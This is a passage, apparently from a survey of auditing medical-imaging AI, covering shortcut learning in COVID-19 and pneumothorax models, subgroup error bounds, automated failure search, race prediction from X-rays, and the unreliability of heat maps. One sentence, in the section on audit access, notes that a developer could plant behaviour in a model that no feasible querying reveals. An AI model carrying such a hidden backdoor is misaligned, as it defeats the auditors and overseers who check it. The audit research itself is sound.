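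The gap might have arisen because the second task was harder. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and possibly normal lungs. To check this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained.

Guided by heat maps, they then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images,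 also raised the odds. Once auditors have decided what to swap, they can run this kind of test without access to the network's weights.

More troublingly, the half of the performance that survived may also have come partly from features unrelated to the disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals as well as at the old ones, and shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. A network could therefore use these features and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but this is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the surviving half came from features unrelated to the disease. Still, the external score of 0.70 or 0.76 is an upper limit on what the lungs contributed, not an estimate.

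Auditors can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from negative ones with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result does not rule out shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

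### Scoring the groups inside a test set

A model can also fail at its own hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet. Most of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax case in the test set, and the researchers scored the two groups separately. The AUROC was 0.940 with a drain and 0.770 without one, compared with a respectable 0.87 overall.

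The difference matters because patients with a drain are already being treated, and their collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is usually harmless by then. The model performed worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal. Its positive results were correct 60% of the time in patients without drains, compared with 90% in patients with them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, but this may be too high. If the overall AUROC and the AUROCs for cases with and without a drain all use the same healthy patients, the overall figure is the average of the other two, weighted by group size. An overall AUROC of 0.87 then implies that about 59% had a drain. The manual annotations that Pedersen and colleagues used show drains in 1,692 of 2,665 test cases from the same source, or 63%. If the share is lower than reported, the failure is just as serious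 and affects more patients.

The radiologist in this case used what the researchers call error auditing, which means looking for a pattern in a model's mistakes and then measuring it. This takes relatively little work and needs no list of groups in advance, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may contribute too few mistakes to form one. The alternative, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, is to decide beforehand which groups matter and label all of them. They did this for a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in one uncommon location and 90.0% of those a radiologist described as subtle. These are the fractures for which a doctor would most want help. Even a professional body's list would leave out any group the body had not thought of, though, and new treatments can make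 the list out of date.

### How much a small group can prove

Splitting a test set into groups leaves fewer patients in each, and this limits what a good result can show. Suppose a model makes no errors at all in n cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

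(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model makes no errors on 300 test cases, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If it makes no errors on 5,000 cases, the bound is 0.06%. But a group that makes up 2% of those 5,000 patients has only 100 cases, so the error rate for that group could still be as high as 3%, fifty times the bound for the whole test set. A single error in the 100 cases raises the group's bound to about 4.7%.

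The bound on missed diagnoses is weaker still, because only sick patients can be missed. If 10 of the 100 patients have the disease and the model finds all 10, it could still miss about 26% of such patients. Test sets contain even fewer patients with combinations of rare characteristics. If 2% of patients have a rare scanner type and 2% have a rare anatomy, and the two are unrelated, a test set of 5,000 will contain about two patients with both.

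In the hip-fracture audit, for example, the test set included 643 fractures but only 38 subtle ones, so although the model's measured sensitivity on subtle fractures was 90%, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. The audit established that the model was worse on subtle fractures, but not how much worse.

These figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the model will see. A perfect score on 300 patients from one hospital gives no bound for another hospital. If an auditor computes a 95% bound for each of twenty groups, one of those bounds could well be too low.

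### Searching for failing groups by computer

Because people overlook groups of patients, several researchers have tried to automate the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the hidden values from just before the model's final output, grouped similar patients with a standard clustering method, and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. A human auditor looking at the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. The same method separated almost nothing on X-rays of bones and joints.

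Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended the idea to radiology reports and to metadata, the information that a scanner stores with each image. Their program needs only the audited model's predictions, not its weights, and works in four steps:

1. A separate medical model, BioMedCLIP, converts each patient's image, report and metadata into lists of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. The program joins the lists and compresses them.
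2. A clustering algorithm looks for patients who resemble each other and also share the same true label and the same prediction. Patients whom the model gets wrong in the same way therefore tend to end up together.
3. The program compares the words in a failing cluster's reports and metadata with those of correctly classified patients who have the same label, and lists the words that are unusually common.
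4. It checks whether each word also matches the failing images better than the correctly classified ones.

To test the program, Liu and her colleagues deliberately trained models with one of three faults. One model learned from images in which tubes and other devices went along with the absence of pneumothorax. Another saw very few side views of enlarged hearts. The third had wrong labels on 30% of the frontal images with an abnormality. Each experiment ran 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The table gives the share of the ten images most firmly assigned to a cluster that really had the planted characteristic:

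| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All misclassified images, without a search | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The search was a clear improvement for the side views and a modest one for the devices. The list of words included relevant terms, with "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the metadata record the viewing angle, so the input already contained the answer. For wrong labels, most versions did no better than looking at all the mistakes. Adding more information did not reliably help.

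The results probably overstate how well the method works. In each run the program could return up to five clusters, and Liu and colleagues reported the one with the highest share, which they could identify only because they had planted the fault themselves. A real auditor would have to examine every cluster without knowing whether any was meaningful. The experiments also included only models whose accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points between the groups. In every test set the failing group made up at least 20% of patients, but many dangerous failures affect much smaller groups.

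*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a more basic weakness of clustering. Training encourages a network to discard variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a scanner processes an image. If those differences cause errors but have largely vanished from the hidden values, clusters built from these values may not separate the affected patients. Sorting patients by recorded characteristics does not help either, because hospitals seldom record such differences.

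### Patients' race in medical images

Radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest and other X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

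The researchers then tested possible explanations and ruled out many, but did not find the right one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information made almost no difference, nor did restricting the data to one hospital or one type of scanner. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Even a version shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.

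Other kinds of data give a mixed picture. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race with similar accuracy. Any success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between the groups, and it did not carry over well to another institution. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. The heart study does not refute the X-ray results, since an X-ray may contain information that an ultrasound does not, but it suggests that an unexplained ability can have an ordinary cause that nobody has checked.

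Gichoya and her colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results, like those of linear probes, show only that the information is available. But they remove the common reassurance that a model cannot treat patients differently by race if it never receives race as an input. Gichoya and her colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified more Black and female patients as healthy than White and male patients.

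Auditors must do further work to establish whether the model causes a gap of this kind, because one group may simply have more of the findings that are hard to detect. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by drawing the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group before comparing them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax models were more confident when a chest drain was present, in both sexes and in both sick and healthy patients, so it tested whether unequal numbers of drains explained the difference in accuracy between men and women. Auditors need to know patients' sex or race to make these comparisons, so they cannot make them if a hospital withholds those details to protect its patients.

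### Generated images judged by dermatologists

An auditor who cannot guess which feature a model relies on can use a second network to search for it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this approach to five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were consumer smartphone apps.

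For each program, the researchers trained an image generator to turn a photograph of a lesion into two realistic variants, one that the program would classify as benign and one as malignant. They modified an existing method so that the generator would change only what affected the program's output. If the malignant variant has a darker lesion and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, both changes should have raised the score, even though nobody had chosen to test the effect of spots.

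Two dermatologists first helped remove variants with visible flaws. They then examined thousands of pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which image was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and noted every feature that differed. Counting these notes across many pairs produced a description of each program rather than a collection of single examples.

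Darker pigmentation, which dermatologists also regard as a warning sign, was the most frequent difference for all five programs. Three programs responded to irregular networks of pigment, another recognised sign. But the programs also used features that are probably irrelevant, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. One program, trained only on ordinary photographs, treated darker pigment as a sign of a harmless lesion in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. None of the five programs performed satisfactorily on the only test set known not to overlap with their training images.

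The counts measure how often a feature changed, not how strongly it affected the score. A feature that appears in few photographs will have a low count even if it is decisive in those few. The method also misses changes that have a large effect on the score but are too subtle for a dermatologist to notice. This limitation is serious given the results on race, where networks used something that experts could not identify.

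### Can training remove a shortcut?

Researchers first found shortcuts in older networks, but newer ones have them too. Pedersen and colleagues cite work in which six newer models, including MedCLIP, all performed better on images with drains than on images without them.

Researchers have made more progress in removing shortcuts that the developer already knows about. An early attempt, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), trained a pneumonia network against a second network that predicted the direction of the X-ray beam from the first network's hidden values. The pneumonia network learned to keep this information out of its hidden values, and its results at outside hospitals improved.

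In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared this method with several others. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on a selection of images in which 95% of the patients fitted a simple rule linking the disease to one sex, so a network could do well in training by recognising the patient's sex. They then tested the networks on three sets of images: the standard test set, one in which sex and disease were unrelated, and one in which the rule was reversed.

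An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.79 both on the standard test set and on one where sex and disease were unrelated. When the relationship between sex and disease was reversed, its AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor with only the first two results would have seen a mediocre but stable model. The simplest remedy, showing the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often during training, raised the AUROC to 0.84 on the reversed set and 0.88 on the other two. The adversarial method on its own reached only 0.64 on the reversed set.

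Combining this rebalancing with a penalty on the hidden values gave the best results. The network stores information about disease and sex in separate parts, and the penalty applies whenever the two parts are statistically related. The combined method reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the reversed set, hardly better than rebalancing alone, but it left less information about sex in the part reserved for disease. From that part, a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex in 67% of cases after rebalancing alone and 54% after the combined method, where guessing would give 50%. On retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the shortcut, the combined method scored 0.98 on the reversed test, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

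This was a hard test of the remedies, because a 95% correlation is stronger than most that occur naturally, and the networks depended less on the shortcut when the correlation was weaker. The test was easier in another way, because Müller and Berens knew what the shortcut was and had a label for it on every image. A developer who has never noticed that one department stores its images in reversed colours cannot rebalance the data to correct for it. Fel and colleagues' approach is promising because they used an automated search instead of labels to find the features they penalised, but it can remove only the features the search finds.

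### What an auditor gains from more access

Most of the audits above needed only query access, meaning the auditor can submit images and see the outputs. Even this access can be incomplete, as with the chest X-ray program that hides all scores of 50 and below. With full query access, an auditor can measure performance at new hospitals and in any labelled group, and can alter images to test whether the model relies on a suspected feature.

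Auditors cannot determine from queries how a model treats a group that has no patients in the test set. They also cannot rule out that the model depends on a feature no one thought to vary, because even a small X-ray can be changed in too many ways to test them all. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer could plant behaviour in a model that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

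In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors of AI systems in general should get more than this. They distinguish access to a model's inner workings from access to information about how its makers built and use it, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. For the diagnostic models discussed here, the difference looks like this:

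| Access | What the auditor can add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Search efficiently for changes that alter the output, examine hidden values, retrain the model | The image generators in the melanoma audit |
| Training data | Compare disease rates between sources, look for markers and wrong labels, check for overlap with the test set | Pneumonia on 34.2% of images from one hospital and 1.2% from another |
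| Documentation | Learn which hospitals, scanners and patients the developers included, and which failures they already know about | Positive and negative COVID-19 images from separate sources |

The melanoma audit required access to the weights, because the researchers had to train each generator together with the program whose flaws it was meant to reveal. The developers of several other well-known programs declined to share their weights, so those programs went unexamined. But weights alone don't reliably show where a shortcut came from. Auditors of the network that recognised Mount Sinai's departments found nothing in it to suggest that the colours were reversed, and discovered this by looking at the images.

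Training data and documentation can reveal a problem before anyone runs the model. In the COVID-19 case, a list of the image sources would have been enough to predict the main weakness, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another. But such a list depends on good records. When DeGrave reviewed the published detectors, he found that some of their image collections did not adequately document where the images came from or whether the labels were valid.

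## Do heat maps show what the model used?

Many diagnostic programs colour a scan to show which parts of it influenced the score. The colours come from feature attribution methods, which give each pixel or other input a number for its share in the output. These numbers form a heat map, or saliency map, when drawn over the image. A doctor who sees red over a shadow in the lung will probably assume that the shadow raised the score. Whether the doctor is right depends on the method, and different methods can give conflicting results for the same model and patient.

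### How software computes a heat map

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score f changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

gᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

The six-weight network from earlier computes a score from an opacity x₁ and a scanner mark x₂. Patient A has an opacity of 3 and a mark of 1. Near these values the score is 2x₁, so the gradient is 2 for the opacity and 0 for the mark. Patient B has an opacity of 1 and a mark of 3. Near these values the score is x₁ + x₂, so both gradients are 1. These gradients hold only for small changes in x₁ and x₂.

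Gradients of single pixels give finely detailed maps that can be hard to interpret. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, some pixel-based methods produce nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore used the coarse feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. For each feature map Aᵏ, their method averages the gradient of the score y over the map's Z positions. It then adds up the maps, weighted by these averages:

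αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

For CheXNet, each αₖ is just wₖ / Z, because the last layer already multiplies the average of each feature map by a weight wₖ. Before the ReLU step, the heat map's 49 values add up exactly to the score z, apart from the constant b. The software then stretches this 7 by 7 grid over the whole X-ray. The locations it shows are only approximate, because each value draws on a much larger area of the X-ray than the square it colours.

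The ReLU step also removes every region that lowered the score. If a scanner mark had lowered the pneumonia score of the woman whom the imaginary model sent home, her Grad-CAM map for pneumonia would leave the mark uncoloured.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the patient's input x with a baseline x′, usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the input:

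IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the baseline is black, any completely black pixel in the patient's image gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a problem for X-rays, where air looks dark and a black area may be the sign of a collapsed lung.

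*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on a rule for sharing costs among several people. SHAP starts from the baseline and switches the features to the patient's values one at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in the score, averaged over all possible orders. For patient B and a baseline of zero, adding the mark last raises the score from 2 to 4, and adding it first raises the score from 0 to 3, so the mark's share is 2.5. An image has too many orders to try them all, so software approximates the average, and it often uses many baselines taken from the training data.

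Here is the share of the score that each method assigns to the scanner mark, with a baseline of no opacity and no mark:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times strength of mark | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 3 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Actual drop when the mark is removed | 0 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP each come with a proof that they are the only method that meets certain reasonable requirements. Both proofs are correct, but their requirements differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs for Integrated Gradients also fix the kind of attribution and the path from the baseline in advance. In an example where the two methods give different answers, Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between them is "somewhat subjective".

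### Do the colours land on the disease?

One way to test a heat map is to compare it with a radiologist's outline of the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, did this for eight methods of producing heat maps, using 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. They also checked whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, whether two copies of the same network gave similar maps, and whether networks of different designs gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one of the four tests.

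The researchers measured overlap with the outlines using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose a radiologist has outlined 1,000 pixels, and a heat map has 2,000 pixels above some threshold, 500 of them inside the outline. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the outline, here 25%. Recall is the share of outlined pixels that are highlighted, here 50%. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve. A perfect map scores 1, and random noise scores roughly the outlined share of the image, so about 0.02 if the disease covers 2% of it. AUROC would overstate how well the maps match the outlines, because nearly all the pixels are healthy background that is easy to get right.

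| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

In the most damaging comparison, shown in the second row, the researchers averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images and used the result as the "heat map" for every test patient. Only XRAI did significantly better than this average outline. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but colours whole regions instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM was no better than the average outline for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

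The bottom row shows that a hospital should use a network trained on outlines to locate disease, as Arun and colleagues recommend. Comparing heat maps with such a network unfairly favors the network, though, because the classifiers behind the maps were trained without outlines.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, judged heat maps by a fairer standard, how well radiologists agree with each other. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again. The researchers compared the second set of outlines with the first, and did the same with the maps from seven methods. They scored only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so that its misdiagnoses would not count against the maps.

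Grad-CAM on CheXNet's design was the best combination. Averaged over the ten findings, its maps overlapped the first outlines 27% less than the second group's outlines did. Its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower, and the maps were generally worse for findings that were small or had complex shapes. For two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the maps overlapped the first outlines better than the second group's outlines did. This may be due as much to these findings' vague edges as to Grad-CAM, which did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding when only the hottest point counted.

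Neither study shows why a map misses its target. The model may have used something other than the disease, in which case an accurate map should miss, or it may have used the disease and the map may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues make this point themselves, and their results for medical devices are an example. The networks recognised devices such as tubes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point was on a device only 36% of the time. This could be because Grad-CAM's map, which the researchers put at 14 by 14 squares, is too coarse to follow a thin tube, or because the networks had learned to recognise the kind of patient who has one.

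For the same reason, it is hard to fault a method because its maps differ between two copies of a network. If the copies use different features, their heat maps ought to differ. In Arun and colleagues' pneumothorax tests, the most consistent method had an average similarity of 0.64 between two copies, on a scale where 1 means identical, while two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.98. But Zech and his colleagues had found that copies of CheXNet can rank the same patient very differently.

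### Randomising the weights

A more basic test is to replace all the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the heat map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test with the example f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. If a map looks much the same with random weights, it cannot be showing what the network learned and may just be tracing the edges in the image.

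Researchers usually randomise one layer after another, starting from the output, and compare the maps at each step. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps from the fully randomised network differed more from the original maps than maps of two different patients differed from each other. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which had overlapped best with the disease, failed on both. A map that looks right to a radiologist can therefore reflect the image far more than the model. For two other methods, maps from a randomised network matched the pneumonia outlines better than maps from the trained one.

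Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, and so did guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation had failed the original version of the test. A likely reason, given in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), is that the result depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed that paper's version of the test, in which each image contained several objects and the network had to classify only one of them.

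A method's failure on one dataset does not show that it will fail on others. Passing is also only weak evidence that the method works, because a heat map can change with the model's weights and still misrepresent them.

### Models with a planted shortcut

To find out whether the model or the map is at fault, researchers need models whose predictions they can already explain. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, networks estimated children's age group from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto every training image of a child before puberty. In others, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They also planted shortcuts in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

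They then verified that the shortcut had worked by adding the tag to images that the network had assigned to another age group and counting how many switched to "pre-puberty". A network counted as defective if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for each of the three shortcuts.

With both kinds of network available, the researchers could compare heat maps in three ways. Each measure is a similarity between two maps, and they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high:

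- Known shortcut detection compares the defective network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. It should be high.
- Cause for concern compares the defective and the normal network's maps of an untagged image. It should be low, because identical maps would give the user no warning.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of a tagged image. It should also be low, because only the defective network uses the tag.

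These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. Guided backpropagation found the tag most reliably but also gave the most false alarms. An auditor who sees a hospital tag highlighted has a reason to investigate, but no proof that the tag affected the score. The methods did worse with background blur, which none of them reliably revealed, even on blurred images.

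The second row is ambiguous evidence for Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps give no clear warning of an unknown shortcut. For three of the methods, the defective network's maps did look different, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb. But two sound networks can also give different maps, so a user with only one network and no suspicion of a shortcut would not know how to interpret an unusual map.

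A study with 200 people supports the researchers' conclusion more directly. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more doubtful, but only enough to bring the rating to the middle of the scale. The median was also 3 among warned participants who saw the maps. The only median below 3 was a 2, from warned participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, so it can detect only shortcuts that somebody thinks to name. Dog photographs are very different from radiology images, so radiologists might do better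 or worse.

The maps may contain more information than people can see in them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on heat maps from 70 networks of each kind, then used it to classify the rest as defective or normal. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98.7% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, in which people could see nothing unusual.

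This rebuts the claim that the maps contain no trace of the shortcut, but it is of limited use to an auditor. The classifier was trained on dozens of networks with exactly the shortcut it had to detect. Anyone who can build those networks already knows what the shortcut is and could test for it directly.

### An attribution of zero, and what it leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of the problem lies in the mathematics, and no amount of care in reading the maps will remove it. Their theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions:

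- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the patient's immediate neighbourhood and that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, which includes the functions ordinary neural networks can compute.

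Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the score responds when a certain feature changes a little, and has only the attribution to go on. Whatever rule the auditor uses, let its sensitivity be the chance that it flags a model that does respond, and its specificity the chance that it clears a model that does not. Both are for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

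A coin toss does equally well, with 50% for each.

Two models, each with a single feature, show why. For both, the patient's value is x = 2 and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Attribution | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

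The first model's output falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, the slope is −1 for the first half and +1 for the second, so the two halves cancel and the attribution is 0. But raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. The second model's output rises to 1 and stays there. Its attribution is 1, which is the change in x (2) times the average slope (½), but moving x to 1.5 or 2.5 doesn't change the output. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a zero attribution that the model doesn't use a feature, or from a large one that the model is sensitive to the feature at this input.

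The general proof works the same way. One can set the attribution to any number by changing the model somewhere between the patient's value and the baseline, while leaving the model unchanged near the patient's value.

Sundararajan and colleagues had used the second function to argue against plain gradients. They wanted an attribution to account for the difference between outputs of 0 and 1, which the gradient at x = 2 misses. If x is the strength of a shadow on an X-ray, the attribution of 1 is how much the output would fall if there were no shadow, while the gradient of 0 means that making the shadow slightly fainter would not change the output. The mistake is to use one number where the other is needed. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that took SHAP-style values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

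The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. For one very simple family of curves, the researchers proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three of everyday images. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all of the tests. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image tests were harsh for heat maps because they altered one pixel at a time, whereas a doctor wants to know about a whole shadow or chest drain. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values are not complete in this sense.

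Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to change the feature, run the model again, and repeat. Suppose the output can change no faster than L times the input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when the feature varies over a range δ. After n random trials, the test has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and it never flags a model that does not respond. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, the fraction 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.4, so five trials give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of trials grows very fast with the number of features that vary independently. For ten pixels of a watermark, the 0.4 becomes 0.4¹⁰, about one in 9,500, and the researchers estimate that the test would need roughly 20,000 runs. That is still affordable for a computer, but a search over every pixel of an X-ray would not be.

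An auditor who suspects that the model relies on a watermark can alter the whole watermark at once, which takes far fewer runs. Heat maps can help auditors find features worth altering, as they did with the left-right markers in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 audit.

### Comparing the maps of three models

A heat map of one X-ray is hard to judge on its own. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares maps across whole datasets and several models. Its method, OSCAR, tests whether a diagnostic model uses features linked to a characteristic such as the patient's sex. It needs three models: the one being audited, a second trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and a third trained to recognise sex.

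The software divides every heat map into the same regions and ranks them by importance. For each model, it takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then measures how much the audited model's and the sex-recognition model's rankings each differ from the balanced model's, and correlates the two sets of differences. The correlation is high if the audited model and the sex-recognition model rank the same regions higher than the balanced model does.

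In one experiment, the audited model learned to detect pleural effusion from 10,000 X-rays in which, with only 50 exceptions, all the women had the condition and none of the men did. The correlation was at least 0.90 for one network design and at least 0.76 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added exceptions to the training data. A linear probe would have missed the difference, because it could recover the patient's sex from the first design's hidden values almost as well after balanced training (AUROC 0.909) as after biased training (0.924).

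OSCAR still needs every patient's sex to balance the training data, and an auditor who has that information can compare the model's accuracy for sick and healthy men and women. When the researchers did this, the bias was obvious. The heat maps should add the location of the shortcut, but on the X-rays the suspicious regions were spread over much of the image. Reducing the weight of these regions raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 26% to 30% for one design and lowered it from 35% to 33% for the other. On photographs of faces, where the signs of gender are concentrated in the lower part of the face, the same treatment raised the worst-affected group's accuracy from 21% to 75% for one design.

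### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

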